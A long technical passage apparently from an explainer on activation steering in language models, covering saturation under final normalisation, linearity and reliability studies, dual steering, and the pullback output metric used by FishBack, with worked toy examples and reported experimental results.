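To measure how much steering harms performance, the researchers applied the same vectors to multiple-choice questions on international law, medical genetics and high-school computer science. The probability of the correct answer was highest near r = 0 and fell roughly as a parabola on both sides, though the drop was still moderate at r = 2.5. The chat model also did best with little or no steering on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results on the multiple-choice questions.

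These results fit the paper's practical advice to steer only a little, because at small strengths the gain grows linearly with strength and the loss quadratically. How small the strength should be depends on the constants, and a model that starts with a score near −1 may need stronger steering.

### The limit set by the last normalisation

According to the theorem, steering can bring the score arbitrarily close to +1, and a corollary extends this to any prompt, including a jailbreak. This would require the log-odds to rise without limit, which they can't do in a real model because the final normalisation limits the length of h.

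The paper's formula for the output leaves out this normalisation and applies the unembedding matrix directly to the last layer's state. The derivation still works if δ is the change in h after normalisation, but then |δ| can't keep growing in proportion to r. Wolf and colleagues assume proportional growth only for small strengths, where their measurements support it, but the corollary relies on large ones. They remark that monotonic growth of |δ| would be enough, but |δ| could grow monotonically and still level off.

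We can see the effect in the three-word model. We start from the state after "He is my", (4, 0), and steer towards "mother" by adding r times (−1, 1). As before, we assume that the normalisation rescales every vector to length 4.

| Strength r | Log-odds of mother against father, no normalisation | With normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 12 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 36 | 5.6 |

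With normalisation, the log-odds of "mother" over "father" never exceed 5.7, so "mother" can be at most about 290 times as likely as "father". The probability of "mother" levels off at 0.94.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove the general result for a transformer. As the steering strength r grows, the added vector outweighs everything else in the residual stream, and after normalisation only its direction remains. The logits therefore approach those produced by the normalised steering vector alone. This limit is the same for every prompt, so in the limit neither jailbreaks nor ordinary questions affect the model's output.

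In their experiments, steering towards joy at a strength of 200 made tokens such as "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" the most likely, and steering towards medicine at the same strength favoured "cardiovascular" and "patients". With a vector for lying, the likely words included "thieves" and "truth". A model that produces such words about lying is not necessarily telling lies.

### Tests of the straight line

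Between no steering and this limit, the log-odds may still rise in a straight line. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested this with statements from the collection that supplied the LLaMA clusters. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether each statement was something it would say, for five personas such as psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. The steering vector was the difference between the average hidden states of two contrasting sets of texts, added at a single layer. They also put up to 128 example answers in the prompt. Their formula for the log-odds of an answer that fits the persona is

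L = a·m + b + γN^(1−α),

where m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and a, b, γ and α are fitted constants. The formula's predictions for strengths left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's average probabilities.

This result doesn't follow from the algebra of the softmax alone. "Yes" fits the persona for half of the statements and "No" for the other half. As with the swapped options in tests for sycophancy, a fixed vector added to the final hidden state would make the fitting answer more likely on one half and less likely on the other. The persona can become stronger on both halves only if the layers above the steered one turn the change into a "Yes" or a "No" depending on the statement. The softmax also doesn't guarantee that the result is linear in m, so the linearity is a finding about this trained model.

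The relationship was linear only for steering strengths between −3 and 3 for psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the two nihilist personas. Steering typically worked at only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect in another model, phi-4-mini.

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the log-odds at higher steering strengths in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using pairs of complete answers in which one showed a trait and the other showed its opposite. As strength increased, the log-odds between the two answers rose almost linearly at first, then bent, and finally became flat. The answers' combined probability, a proxy for how well the model still does its task, was highest near zero strength and fell on either side.

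Xu and colleagues attribute this to strong steering pushing hidden states out of the region that the later layers learned to handle. Their curves account for over 95% of the variation in most settings. But the curve for the log-odds has nine adjustable constants, so a good fit is weak evidence for the explanation. In the three-word model, the normalisation alone produces a nearly straight rise followed by a plateau.

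Vectors trained for their effect on the output can evidently steer a model better than the line between the centres of two clusters. In one of the researchers' comparisons, on a test of psychopathic traits, both models scored 50% without steering. Steering along the difference between the two groups' average hidden states, the most obvious separating direction, raised this to only 53% in Gemma and 55% in Qwen. The vectors that the researchers trained reached 88% to 99%.

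### Prompts that move the wrong way

The average effect of a steering vector can hide large differences between prompts. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) trained steering vectors on 250 examples per behaviour and tested them on 500 others. The vectors moved the average logit difference in the intended direction, but 29% to 43% of examples moved the opposite way, depending on the type of prompt used in training. For the six behaviours hardest to steer, about half of the examples moved the opposite way.

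If steering lowers the log-odds of a good answer on a prompt, the assumption of the first theorem fails there, because a change in the final hidden state that separated good from bad answers could only raise them. The figures do not carry over directly to Llama 2, since Wolf and colleagues used another kind of vector and added it at many layers. But their curves are averages over 100 prompts, and such an average can rise smoothly while results get worse on a third of the prompts.

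To compute a steering vector, one subtracts the hidden state of each bad example from that of its good counterpart and averages the differences. The directions of these differences seem to matter most for how reliably the vector steers. When the directions are similar, steering has larger effects and moves fewer examples the wrong way. Their similarity also predicts how well the steering vector separates the good examples from the bad ones. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that inconsistent directions, rather than inconsistent lengths, are the main cause of unreliable steering. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that a vector's reliability depends on how strongly the good and bad states separate.

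Separation in hidden space helps predict whether steering will work, but it does not guarantee a change in the output. For example, two groups of states can lie on opposite sides of a boundary while each pair differs mostly in some other direction. The average difference then points across the boundary but describes few of the pairs well.

Another possible reason is that no single straight line leads from bad states to good ones. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) estimated distances along curved paths through regions where hidden states occur, and these often differed considerably from straight-line distances. Curvature may not account for all of the difference, because their method also lengthens paths through regions where its estimates are uncertain. Steering along a curve worked better than steering along a straight line on several traits in two small models,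 which makes this explanation more plausible.

### Weights that change, or factors that multiply

If a model's output is a mixture of two fixed distributions, one for good behaviour and one for bad, steering would change their weights. Bigelow and colleagues give roughly this account, in which the model averages over possible concepts, such as a persona and its absence, and steering changes the prior probability of each. The steering strength m then adds to the log-odds between the concepts, just as prompt text changed the odds between components in the earlier theory of jailbreaks.

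Adding rv to the final hidden state multiplies the output probabilities by the softmax of Uv raised to the power r, then rescales them to sum to 1. On questions with only two answers, this can give the same predictions as changing the weight of a persona. If the persona always gives one answer and its absence always gives the other, the probability of the first answer equals the persona's weight, and it follows the same S-shaped curve as a softmax with linear log-odds. A correlation of 0.98 on yes-or-no questions is therefore consistent with both accounts.

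When the vocabulary has more than two tokens, steering along a direction v can raise a token's probability and then lower it. Steering multiplies each token's probability by a factor that depends on u_i · v, where u_i is the unembedding of token i, and then renormalises. The log-probability of token i therefore changes at the rate (u_i − m) · v, where m is the mean unembedding, weighted by the current probabilities. As steering shifts probability towards tokens with a high u_i · v, m · v rises. Most tokens gain probability until m · v exceeds their u_i · v, and lose it afterwards. In a mixture of two distributions, by contrast, steadily increasing the weight of one moves each token's probability steadily from its value in the other distribution to its value in that one.

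This is why the probability of "friend" peaked at the midpoint in the three-word model, while averaging the two distributions left it unchanged. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probabilities of most tokens rise and then fall in their simplified model, and they observed the same pattern in real models. For example, when they steered towards evil, the probabilities of most of the related words they tracked rose and then fell, while a few kept rising and eventually dominated the output.

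This counts against steering only reweighting one fixed good distribution and one fixed bad one. It doesn't rule out mixtures with more components, because a third component can gain weight and then lose it. The plots extend to strengths of 200, far beyond practical use. At mild strengths, many tokens have not yet reached their peak, so a mixture and a product are harder to distinguish.

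## Changing one concept in Gemma without disturbing other words

Moving a hidden state in a straight line can raise the probability of words unrelated to the intended change. For example, the probability of "friend" rose as the state moved from "father" to "mother". Park and colleagues propose dual steering, which follows a curved path and keeps unrelated words closer to their original probabilities. They tested it on Google's Gemma-3-4B and on MetaCLIP-2, Meta's model for matching images to captions. Dual steering usually disturbed other outputs less than ordinary steering, which adds a vector directly to the hidden state, but its advantage was smaller with the kind of vector researchers use most often.

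### A second set of coordinates for the output

Dual steering works with the mean unembedding, the average of the rows u_i weighted by the model's probabilities:

m(h) = Σ_i p_i u_i.

This is the gradient of A(h), the log of the softmax denominator.

If every direction in hidden space affects the output, different hidden states always have different mean unembeddings. Either h or m(h) then specifies the output, and Park and colleagues call these its primal and dual coordinates. If we ignore the last normalisation, h can be any vector, but m(h) is a positively weighted average of the rows of U, so it always lies inside their convex hull.

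The KL divergence links the two sets of coordinates. Between hidden states h and h′, the log-probability of token i differs by u_i · (h − h′) − A(h) + A(h′). Averaging this over tokens with the probabilities at h replaces u_i with m(h), which gives

KL(P_h ‖ P_h′) = A(h′) − A(h) − m(h) · (h′ − h).

The right-hand side is the Bregman divergence of A. It is the gap at h′ between A and the flat surface that touches A at h, and it is never negative because A curves upwards. If A(h) were half the squared length of h, the gap would be half the squared distance between h and h′, and m(h) would equal h. *Cramer-Rao Lower Bound and Information Geometry* (2013) identifies this special case with Euclidean geometry. For a softmax, the coordinates h and m(h) differ, and a straight line in one is generally curved in the other.

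### Two midpoints

The three-word example is easier to follow here with different unembeddings: (−1, 0) for "father", (1, 0) for "mother" and (0, 2) for "friend". The hidden state h is (−2, 0.5) after "He is my" and (2, 0.5) after "She is my". All the logits are 2 lower than before, so the probabilities are the same. The first entry of h now sets the logits of "father" and "mother", and the second sets only the logit of "friend".

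| | Hidden state h | Mean unembedding m | Probabilities (father, mother, friend) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After "He is my" | (−2, 0.5) | (−0.71, 0.53) | (0.72, 0.01, 0.27) |
| After "She is my" | (2, 0.5) | (0.71, 0.53) | (0.01, 0.72, 0.27) |
| Midpoint in h | (0, 0.5) | (0, 1.15) | (0.21, 0.21, 0.58) |
| Midpoint in m | (0, −0.16) | (0, 0.53) | (0.37, 0.37, 0.27) |

The midpoint in h again acts like a logical AND, while the midpoint in m acts like an OR. The midpoint in m is the better compromise when the KL divergence is measured from the end points to the midpoint, with an average of 0.44 compared with 0.64 for the midpoint in h. When the divergence is measured from the midpoint to the end points, the midpoint in h is better, with an average of 0.78 compared with 0.97 for the midpoint in m.

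### When the second midpoint is a mixture

In the table, the midpoint in m is exactly the average of the two distributions. In general, the midpoint only has the same mean unembedding as the average of the two distributions, because a mixture's mean unembedding is the average of its components' mean unembeddings, with the same weights. The two can still give different probabilities to individual tokens, so Park and colleagues' claim that the midpoint in general "corresponds to a linear mixture of the two distributions" is too strong.

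The outputs of a softmax form an exponential family, a set of distributions whose log-probabilities are linear in the parameters, apart from a normalising term. A theorem in *A Tractable Pseudo-Metric on Non-Parametric Exponential Statistical Manifolds via SPD Geometry* (2026) describes the member of such a family closest to a given distribution, measured by the KL divergence from that distribution. This closest member depends only on averages such as the mean unembedding. The midpoint in m is therefore the model's best approximation to the mixture, and equals the mixture only if the model can produce it.

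In the one-dimensional version of the example, the two kinds of midpoint coincide. The hidden states −2 and 2 have their midpoint at h = 0. Their mean unembeddings are −0.85 and 0.85, so the midpoint in m is 0, which also corresponds to h = 0. Both midpoints therefore raise the probability of "friend" from 0.12 to 0.33, while the mixture leaves it at 0.12.

*Annealing Between Distributions by Averaging Moments* (Grosse, Maddison and Salakhutdinov, 2013) had already compared the same two kinds of average as ways of moving gradually from a simple distribution to a complicated one. In its example, averaging the dual coordinates of two distant bell curves gives a single bell curve, stretched along the line between the two centres so that it covers both, whereas a mixture of the two has two peaks.

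Normalised products avoid this problem because the weighted geometric mean of two model outputs is always another output of the same model. *Information-Geometric Decomposition of Generalization Error in Unsupervised Learning* (2026) therefore treats this mean as the natural average within an exponential family.

Gemma-3-4B has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, but its hidden states have only a few thousand entries. Matching the mean unembedding therefore fixes only a few thousand averages and leaves most of the distribution undetermined. However, Park and colleagues' plots of the midpoint between "Paris" and "Berlin" show both cities keeping substantial probability, so the approximation can be good for likely words.

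Ideally, the midpoint in m would have the same expected score for good or bad behaviour as the mixture. This is guaranteed only if each token's score is a linear function of its unembedding, plus a constant. For example, to guarantee that the midpoint preserves the total probability of insults, there must be a vector a and a number b for which a · u_i + b is 1 for every insult and 0 for every other token. This condition is much stricter than having a flat boundary between the two groups of unembeddings. So halfway between a good state and a bad one, even in the dual coordinates, the model may behave badly more or less often than the average of the two.

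### A probe is not a displacement

Ordinary steering with a probe w replaces the hidden state h with h + tw, where t is the strength. Park and colleagues object that this adds two different kinds of vector. A hidden state is a position, and the difference between two hidden states is a displacement. A probe is a rule that turns a position into a number, w · h.

The objection affects the result in the three-word model. Suppose we add half of every hidden state's first entry to its second entry, and change the unembedding of "friend" from (0, 2) to (−1, 2) to compensate. Every text then gets the same logits as before. The best probe for "mother" against "father" is also still (2, 0), because the log-odds of the two words are still twice the first entry of h.

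The state after "He is my" is (−2, 0.5) in the original model and (−2, −0.5) in the rebuilt one. Adding twice the probe, (4, 0), makes "mother" the most likely word in both. The probability of "friend" is 0.27 both before and after the addition in the original model, but it falls below 0.01 in the rebuilt one. The side effect of adding the probe therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates that can't be determined from the model's outputs.

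Adding the difference between the states after "She is my" and "He is my" works equally well in both versions, because this difference changes with the coordinates just as the states do. It is (4, 0) in the original model and (4, 2) in the rebuilt one. The usual steering vector is the difference between the average hidden states of two groups of texts, so the objection doesn't apply to it either.

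The mean unembedding is the same kind of vector as a probe. It is an average of rows of U, and each row, like a probe, turns a hidden state into a number. Dual steering therefore adds the probe to the mean unembedding and looks for the hidden state h_t that produces the result:

m(h_t) = m(h_0) + tw.

In the three-word example, w = (2, 0) changes only the first entry of m. The second entry is twice the probability of "friend", so that probability stays constant. The table compares the two paths at points where "mother" has the same share of the combined probability of "father" and "mother".

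| Share of "mother" | Ordinary steering: hidden state | Probability of "friend" | Dual steering: hidden state | Probability of "friend" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | (−2, 0.5) | 0.27 | (−2, 0.5) | 0.27 |
| 0.12 | (−1, 0.5) | 0.47 | (−1, 0.05) | 0.27 |
| 0.50 | (0, 0.5) | 0.58 | (0, −0.16) | 0.27 |
| 0.88 | (1, 0.5) | 0.47 | (1, 0.05) | 0.27 |
| 0.98 | (2, 0.5) | 0.27 | (2, 0.5) | 0.27 |

Ordinary and dual steering end at the same state here, so ordinary steering does harm only if it stops partway. In the rebuilt model, ordinary steering would end at a different state, while dual steering would give the same probabilities as before.

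### What dual steering preserves

Park and colleagues define a concept by pairs of tokens that differ only in that concept, such as "father" and "mother" or "uncle" and "aunt". All other tokens are neutral. They call an output concept-factorizable if the concept divides every pair in the same proportions, so that

P(mother) = P(parent) × P(female), and P(aunt) = P(parent's sibling) × P(female).

In the off-target distribution, each pair counts as a single item and each neutral token remains its own item. An ideal change from male to female would move probability from "father" to "mother" and from "uncle" to "aunt" without changing this distribution.

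Their main theorem concerns the hidden states with a given probe score, w · h = c. Its first part is about the state among these whose output has the smallest KL divergence from the original output. This state has mean unembedding m(h_0) + tw for some t, so dual steering reaches it. By the Bregman formula, the state minimises A(h) − m(h_0) · h on the plane w · h = c. At the minimum, the gradient m(h) − m(h_0) must be perpendicular to the plane, so it is a multiple of w. This argument works for any vector w, whether or not it detects a concept.

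The second part says that the same state also preserves the off-target distribution as well as possible. It needs two further assumptions: the probe gives the exact probability of the concept, σ(w · h + b), for every h, and the outputs are concept-factorizable. The KL divergence from the original output to the new one then splits into two terms:

- the divergence between the old and new concept probabilities, multiplied by the total probability of the pairs before steering;
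- the divergence between the old and new off-target distributions.

The probe score c determines the new concept probability, so the first term is the same for every state with that score. Minimising the whole divergence over these states therefore minimises the second term.

The same argument fails for ordinary steering. Moving h along a straight line minimises the KL divergence in the opposite order, from the new output to the original. Here the multiplier in the first term is the total probability of the pairs after steering, so moving probability away from the pairs can reduce the term. Park and colleagues give this as the reason unrelated words gain probability. In the three-word example, of all outputs in which "father" and "mother" are equally likely, the one that minimises this divergence gives "friend" a probability of 0.58.

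The assumptions of the second part are very strong. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *FishBack* that an output is concept-factorizable exactly when every pair has the same log-odds. The theorem needs this at the starting state and at every state with the target score, where the log-odds must also equal w · h + b. For a plain softmax, this is possible only if b is zero and the two unembeddings in every pair differ by exactly w. With a single pair, as in the three-word example, one can choose w to be that difference. But in a trained model, the unembeddings of hundreds of verbs will not all differ from those of their past tenses by exactly the same vector.

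Park and colleagues acknowledge that factorisation may fail in practice, but argue that the two methods still move probability differently when it does. The second part is therefore better understood as an explanation of why dual steering should help than as a guarantee that it will help in Gemma.

### Following the curved path

Adding a large multiple of w to the mean unembedding may give a point outside the convex hull of the unembeddings, which no hidden state can produce. In the three-word example, t is the amount of probability that moves from "father" to "mother". "Father" starts at 0.72, so t must stay below 0.72.

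Even inside the hull, finding the hidden state for a given mean unembedding is difficult. *q-Paths* (2021) notes that this inverse often has no closed formula in exponential families. Park and colleagues therefore take many small steps in h. A small step Δh changes the mean unembedding by approximately F Δh, where F is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings under the model's current probabilities:

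F = Σ_i p_i (u_i − m)(u_i − m)ᵀ.

To move the mean unembedding by a small amount εw, one solves F Δh = εw for the step Δh, then recomputes F at the new state. In the example, the first step from the state after "He is my" points along (1, −0.48), so it makes "mother" more likely relative to "father" and lowers the logit of "friend".

This equation often has no usable solution in a real model. If almost all the probability is on "father" and "uncle", F describes the variation between those two words and hardly any between male and female words. To make the equation solvable, the algorithm adds a small multiple of the identity matrix:

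(F + αI) v = w,

with α = 0.005 in the experiments. It then takes a step of fixed length in the direction of v. When the likely tokens do not vary at all in the direction w, v is simply w/α, and the step is the same as in ordinary steering. As such steps give some probability to the female words, F begins to include the difference between the two groups, and the path can follow the dual direction more closely.

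Measurements along the path agree with this description. The change in the mean unembedding aligned poorly with w at first, then more closely, then less closely again as the output approached the edge of the hull. Under ordinary steering, the change was less aligned with w throughout. To make the computation manageable, Park and colleagues calculated F from the 20,000 most likely tokens and solved the equation approximately, using 20 iterations of a standard method.

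### Verbs in Gemma and pictures in MetaCLIP-2

For Gemma, the concepts were changes from a verb's base form to its third-person, "-ing" or past form, and from English words to French ones. Park and colleagues built a list of more than 300 token pairs with help from Claude, Anthropic's language model. They then took the final hidden states from 10,000 web texts and kept the states whose three most likely next tokens were all on the same side of a concept and had a combined probability of at least 0.7.

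The researchers used two steering vectors for each concept: the difference between the two groups' average hidden states, and the difference between their average mean unembeddings. Both vectors separated the groups well in held-out texts. The researchers applied both steering methods along each vector, starting from test states on the base side and continuing until the target forms had 99.99% of the pairs' total probability.

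MetaCLIP-2 has a softmax over images, given a caption, and the image vectors replace the unembeddings. The concepts here included changes from blue to red in pictures of coloured shapes and from dog to cat in photographs. A picture of a dog with a bicycle is paired with one of a cat with a bicycle. A picture of a dog and a cat together is neutral, so steering should not change its probability.

The experiments compare side effects at equal probability of the target concept, using three measures:

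- The total probability of the pairs, which should stay constant.
- The KL divergence between the off-target distributions before and after steering.
- The change in the ranking of off-target items. For each item, this is the change in one divided by its rank, weighted by its original probability, so a fall from first to second place counts ten times as much as one from tenth to twentieth.

The ranking measure captures changes in the order of items, which can be considerable even when the KL divergence is small. All three measures use probabilities rather than logit differences, for the reasons Park and colleagues gave in the dispute over the two.

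Dual steering did better on all three in the main examples, which used the difference between average mean unembeddings to steer Gemma from English to French and MetaCLIP-2 from yellow to green and from carrot to broccoli. The individual cases resemble the three-word model. One Gemma prompt ended with "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", where "maintain" and "operate" are likely next words. When steering towards the third-person forms, ordinary steering temporarily gave much of their probability to unrelated words such as "to", while dual steering moved it directly to "maintains" and "operates". With the caption "a photo of one cat", ordinary steering towards dogs made a picture of a cat and a dog the most likely image partway through.

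When ordinary steering used the difference between average hidden states, it often did about as well on the first two measures. For several concepts, it kept the pairs' total probability nearly constant and the off-target divergence low, although it still changed the ranking more. Park and colleagues explain that little probability moves to other tokens if the pairs start with almost all of it and the vector favours their tokens over neutral ones. The difference between averages is also a displacement in hidden-state space, so adding it to h avoids the problem with adding a probe.

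For someone who already steers with this vector, the main benefit of dual steering may be a more stable ranking. The benefit is larger when the available vector is a probe.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found independent evidence that the best directions for probing and steering differ. In three chat models, including Gemma-3-12B, they compared directions ranging from the plain difference between the group averages to that of a classifier that corrects for how widely hidden states vary within each group. They measured each direction's steering effect at the same KL divergence on neutral sentences, so that no direction would score better merely by disturbing the model more. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the plain difference than the best direction for probing was.

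Under ideal conditions, multiplying the best classifier by the covariance matrix of the hidden states gives the difference between the averages. This also turns a probe into a displacement, but it uses how hidden states vary between texts, while dual steering uses how unembeddings vary among likely tokens. Sadeghi and Becker did not test dual steering, so their results don't show which conversion works better.

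### Limits of the method

The probes in Park and colleagues' experiments did not meet the theorem's assumption. At the same probe score, states on the dual steering paths usually gave the target concept a lower probability than hidden states from real texts did, so steering to a chosen score could fall short of the intended change. Park and colleagues report that dual steering still preserved other outputs better. Their comparison is reasonable despite the imperfect probes because it matches the two methods by the probability of the target forms, not by probe score.

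The experiments on Gemma also cover only contexts in which three tokens from the pairs already had at least 70% of the probability, so they give little information about prompts where the concept is a minor part of the prediction.

Verb forms suit the method because most verbs have one obvious counterpart for each change. Harmlessness and honesty lack such word-for-word counterparts. A refusal and a harmful answer differ in most of their words, and "Sorry" has no natural counterpart among the first words of a harmful reply. Without pairs, it is unclear what the off-target distribution should be. One could still use the first part of the theorem to keep the whole output as close to the original as possible.

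All three measures of side effects also cover only the next token. If steering replaces "maintain" with "maintains", the rest of the sentence has to continue from a different word. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues calculate how this affects whole texts in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026), where a separate vector steers the final hidden state at each position. They show that the gradient of the KL divergence for a whole text has one part from the current token and another from the tokens that follow. For a text of fixed length, the part from later tokens shrinks with the square of the steering strength, while the part from the current token shrinks only in proportion to it. A next-token measure is therefore adequate for very weak steering, but the proof doesn't cover steering strong enough to replace one word with another.

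Their own method chooses steering vectors that increase a reward, such as a score for correct code, and uses the covariance matrix F to penalise changes in the output. In six of seven combinations of model and task, its best responses earned the highest average reward among the methods they compared. This suggests that the matrix is useful even without token pairs, as long as some other score ranks the outputs.

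Dual steering also changes only the final hidden state, while researchers usually steer earlier layers. F alone cannot predict how a change in those layers affects the output. Park and colleagues leave those layers to future work, and *FishBack* extends the calculation to them by tracing small changes through the rest of the network.

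## Measuring output change from the middle layers

The matrix F from dual steering predicts how a small change in the final hidden state affects the output. But researchers usually look for behavioural directions in the middle layers, and many non-linear steps separate those layers from the softmax. Combining F with the derivatives of the later layers gives an estimate of how much a change in a middle layer will change the output. The estimate is accurate for small changes, but it can be far off for a change as large as the distance between two clusters.

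### Small changes in the logits

When the logits change slightly, the derivatives of the softmax give the change in each probability. For two different tokens i and j,

∂p_i/∂z_i = p_i(1 − p_i) and ∂p_i/∂z_j = −p_i p_j.

Together, these derivatives form the softmax Jacobian, the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ, where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. After "He is my" in the three-word model, the logits are (4, 0, 3) and the matrix is as follows.

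| Effect on the probability of | Logit of father | Logit of mother | Logit of friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Father | 0.201 | −0.010 | −0.191 |
| Mother | −0.010 | 0.013 | −0.004 |
| Friend | −0.191 | −0.004 | 0.195 |

Suppose the logit of "father" falls by 0.1 and that of "mother" rises by 0.1. According to the matrix, the probability of "father" falls by 0.021, that of "mother" rises by 0.002 and that of "friend" rises by 0.019. "Friend" gains more than "mother", although its logit has not changed, because it was already much more likely.

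The KL divergence between the old and new outputs has no first-order term, because it is zero when nothing changes and positive otherwise. Its second-order term is

KL ≈ ½ Δzᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) Δz,

which is half the variance of the logit changes over tokens drawn from p. Adding the same constant to every logit has zero variance, so the formula correctly predicts no change in the output. The table compares it with the exact divergence for increasingly large changes from the same starting state.

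| Change in the logits | Formula | Exact KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| (−0.1, 0.1, 0) | 0.00117 | 0.00119 |
| (−1, 1, 0) | 0.117 | 0.140 |
| (−2, 2, 0) | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| (−4, 4, 0) | 1.86 | 2.83 |

The last change reaches the state after "She is my", where the formula is about a third too low because it uses the variance at the starting state. The variance nearly doubles by the midpoint as probability moves away from "father". The linear prediction for the individual words is even worse, giving "father" a probability of −0.12 and "friend" 1.02.

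For small changes, averaging hidden states and averaging probabilities also give nearly the same result. Between the logits (4, 0, 3) and (3.9, 0.1, 3), the two averages differ by about 0.0001 in the probability of "father". Between the states after "He is my" and "She is my", averaging hidden states gave 0.21 and averaging probabilities gave 0.37. The local formula is therefore most accurate where a normalised product and a mixture are nearly the same.

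### Tracing a change through the later layers

Since Δz = U Δh, the formula for a change in the final hidden state is

KL ≈ ½ Δhᵀ F Δh, with F = Uᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) U.

F is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings, as in dual steering. It is also the output metric at the final layer, because it measures how much a change in h affects the output.

Let x be the hidden state at a middle layer. If the rest of the text stays fixed, the later layers turn a small change Δx into a change of about J Δx in the final hidden state, where J is the matrix of derivatives of h with respect to x. Substituting this into the formula gives

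KL ≈ ½ Δxᵀ G Δx, with G = Jᵀ F J.

G is the pullback of the output metric to the middle layer. By the chain rule, J is the product of the Jacobians of the layers in between, so one can also compute G one layer at a time. If B is the Jacobian of one layer, the metric below that layer is Bᵀ times the metric above it times B.

The toy model shows how J can remove some changes in x and keep others. Suppose the model keeps its original unembeddings and the only later step is a normalisation that rescales x to length 4. From x = (4, 0), a change of (0.1, 0) only lengthens the vector, so the normalisation removes it and the KL divergence is zero. A change of (0, 0.1) has the same length but gives a divergence of about 0.0006. Two clusters that differed only in the length of their vectors would be easy to separate before the normalisation but would give identical outputs.

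Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, tested the formula on 11 models from six families, with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. He made small changes a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each network. Across 99 measurements, the ratio of measured to predicted KL divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224, with no fitted constants. This confirms that the derivatives describe real networks well for small changes. Because the changes were deliberately small, the result does not show how well the formula works for larger ones.

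Picozzi also emphasises that the prediction does not depend on the coordinates chosen for the hidden states. If someone rebuilds a layer in different coordinates and adjusts the later layers to match, G changes accordingly and gives the same divergence, even though ordinary distances between hidden states can change a great deal, as in the rebuilt three-word model.

### How few directions matter

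In *FishBack*, a preprint from May 2026, Wang and colleagues computed G exactly for GPT-2 small, whose hidden states have 768 entries. The eigenvalues of G measure how strongly the output responds to changes in different directions. To count the directions that matter, they took the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues' shares of their total. This effective dimension would be 768 if every direction mattered equally and 1 if only one mattered.

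| Layer | Median effective dimension | Share of 768 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 2.4% |
| 6 | 29 | 3.7% |
| 9 | 117 | 15.2% |
| 11 | 131 | 17.1% |

A wide gap between two clusters at layer 3 could have little effect on the next token unless part of the gap lies along one of the few directions that affect the output.

Ordinary distance treats all directions alike, so it corresponds to a multiple of the identity matrix. The researchers found that the best multiple differed from G by more than 97% at every layer, measured by the square root of the summed squared differences relative to the size of G. This is largely the same finding as the low effective dimension, because a matrix that weighted 30 directions equally and ignored the other 738 would differ from the nearest multiple of the identity by 98%.

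For Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the effective dimension was only 3 to 6 out of 4,096. The researchers estimated it with an approximation that keeps 50 directions and the 1,000 most likely tokens. They chose prompts on which the three most likely tokens together had at least 70% of the probability. Three unembeddings vary in at most two directions, so this choice probably lowered the effective dimension.

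### The least disruptive change

Wang and colleagues use G to find the change in a middle layer that shifts a concept while disturbing the output as little as possible. They start with a probe w on the final hidden state. A small change Δx in the middle layer raises the probe's score by about q · Δx, where q = Jᵀw. The task is to minimise ½ Δxᵀ G Δx while raising the score by a chosen amount ρ, so that q · Δx = ρ. At the minimum, G Δx must be a multiple of q. If G has an inverse, this gives

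Δx = ρ G⁻¹q / (qᵀ G⁻¹ q).

In practice G has many eigenvalues near zero, so a small multiple of the identity is added to it before it is inverted. At the final layer J is the identity, and the rule gives the direction of dual steering's first step. Replacing G with the identity gives a step along q.

A two-entry example shows how the rule reduces the predicted divergence. Suppose G gives the first entry a weight of 100 and the second a weight of 1, and q is (1, 1). To raise the score by 0.1, a step along q changes both entries by 0.05, with a predicted divergence of 0.126. The rule changes the first entry by 0.001 and the second by 0.099, which reduces the divergence to 0.005. If q were (1, 0), both methods would take the same step. The rule helps only if G weights some directions more than others and q includes both heavily and lightly weighted directions.

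The tests used Park and colleagues' verb changes. For each prompt, the researchers steered until the target forms had a chosen share of the verb pairs' probability, between 30% and 90%. They then measured the KL divergence among all other tokens, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. The table gives the median ratio of another method's divergence to FishBack's, so values above 1 mean that FishBack had the lower divergence. It covers four layers of GPT-2 small, and one early and one middle layer of each larger model.

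| Compared with | GPT-2 small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between group averages | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Difference between two single prompts | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| FishBack's procedure without G | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| Best of five other methods in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

FishBack disturbed other tokens less than the usual steering vector (the difference between group averages) did in about 70% of cases. Most of this advantage disappeared at the deepest layers tested in the two larger models, about three quarters of the way through, where only 3 of 36 comparisons were statistically significant. Wang and colleagues attribute this to G being more even at those layers, which leaves less to gain.

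Using F in the middle layers without multiplying by J disturbed other tokens more than using G did in GPT-2 and Qwen, with median ratios between 1.35 and 3.56, while the Llama results were inconclusive. At three of the four layers in GPT-2, using F disturbed other tokens even more than a plain step along q did. The output metric is therefore of little use in a middle layer unless one accounts for the layers above.

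The experiments test a modified version of the closed-form rule. The exact direction sometimes raised the concept's score too slowly, so the researchers fixed how much of each step went along q and used G only for the rest. The comparisons include only cases where both methods reached the target. On Qwen, FishBack reached 68% to 75% of its targets, compared with 23% to 36% for the version without G.

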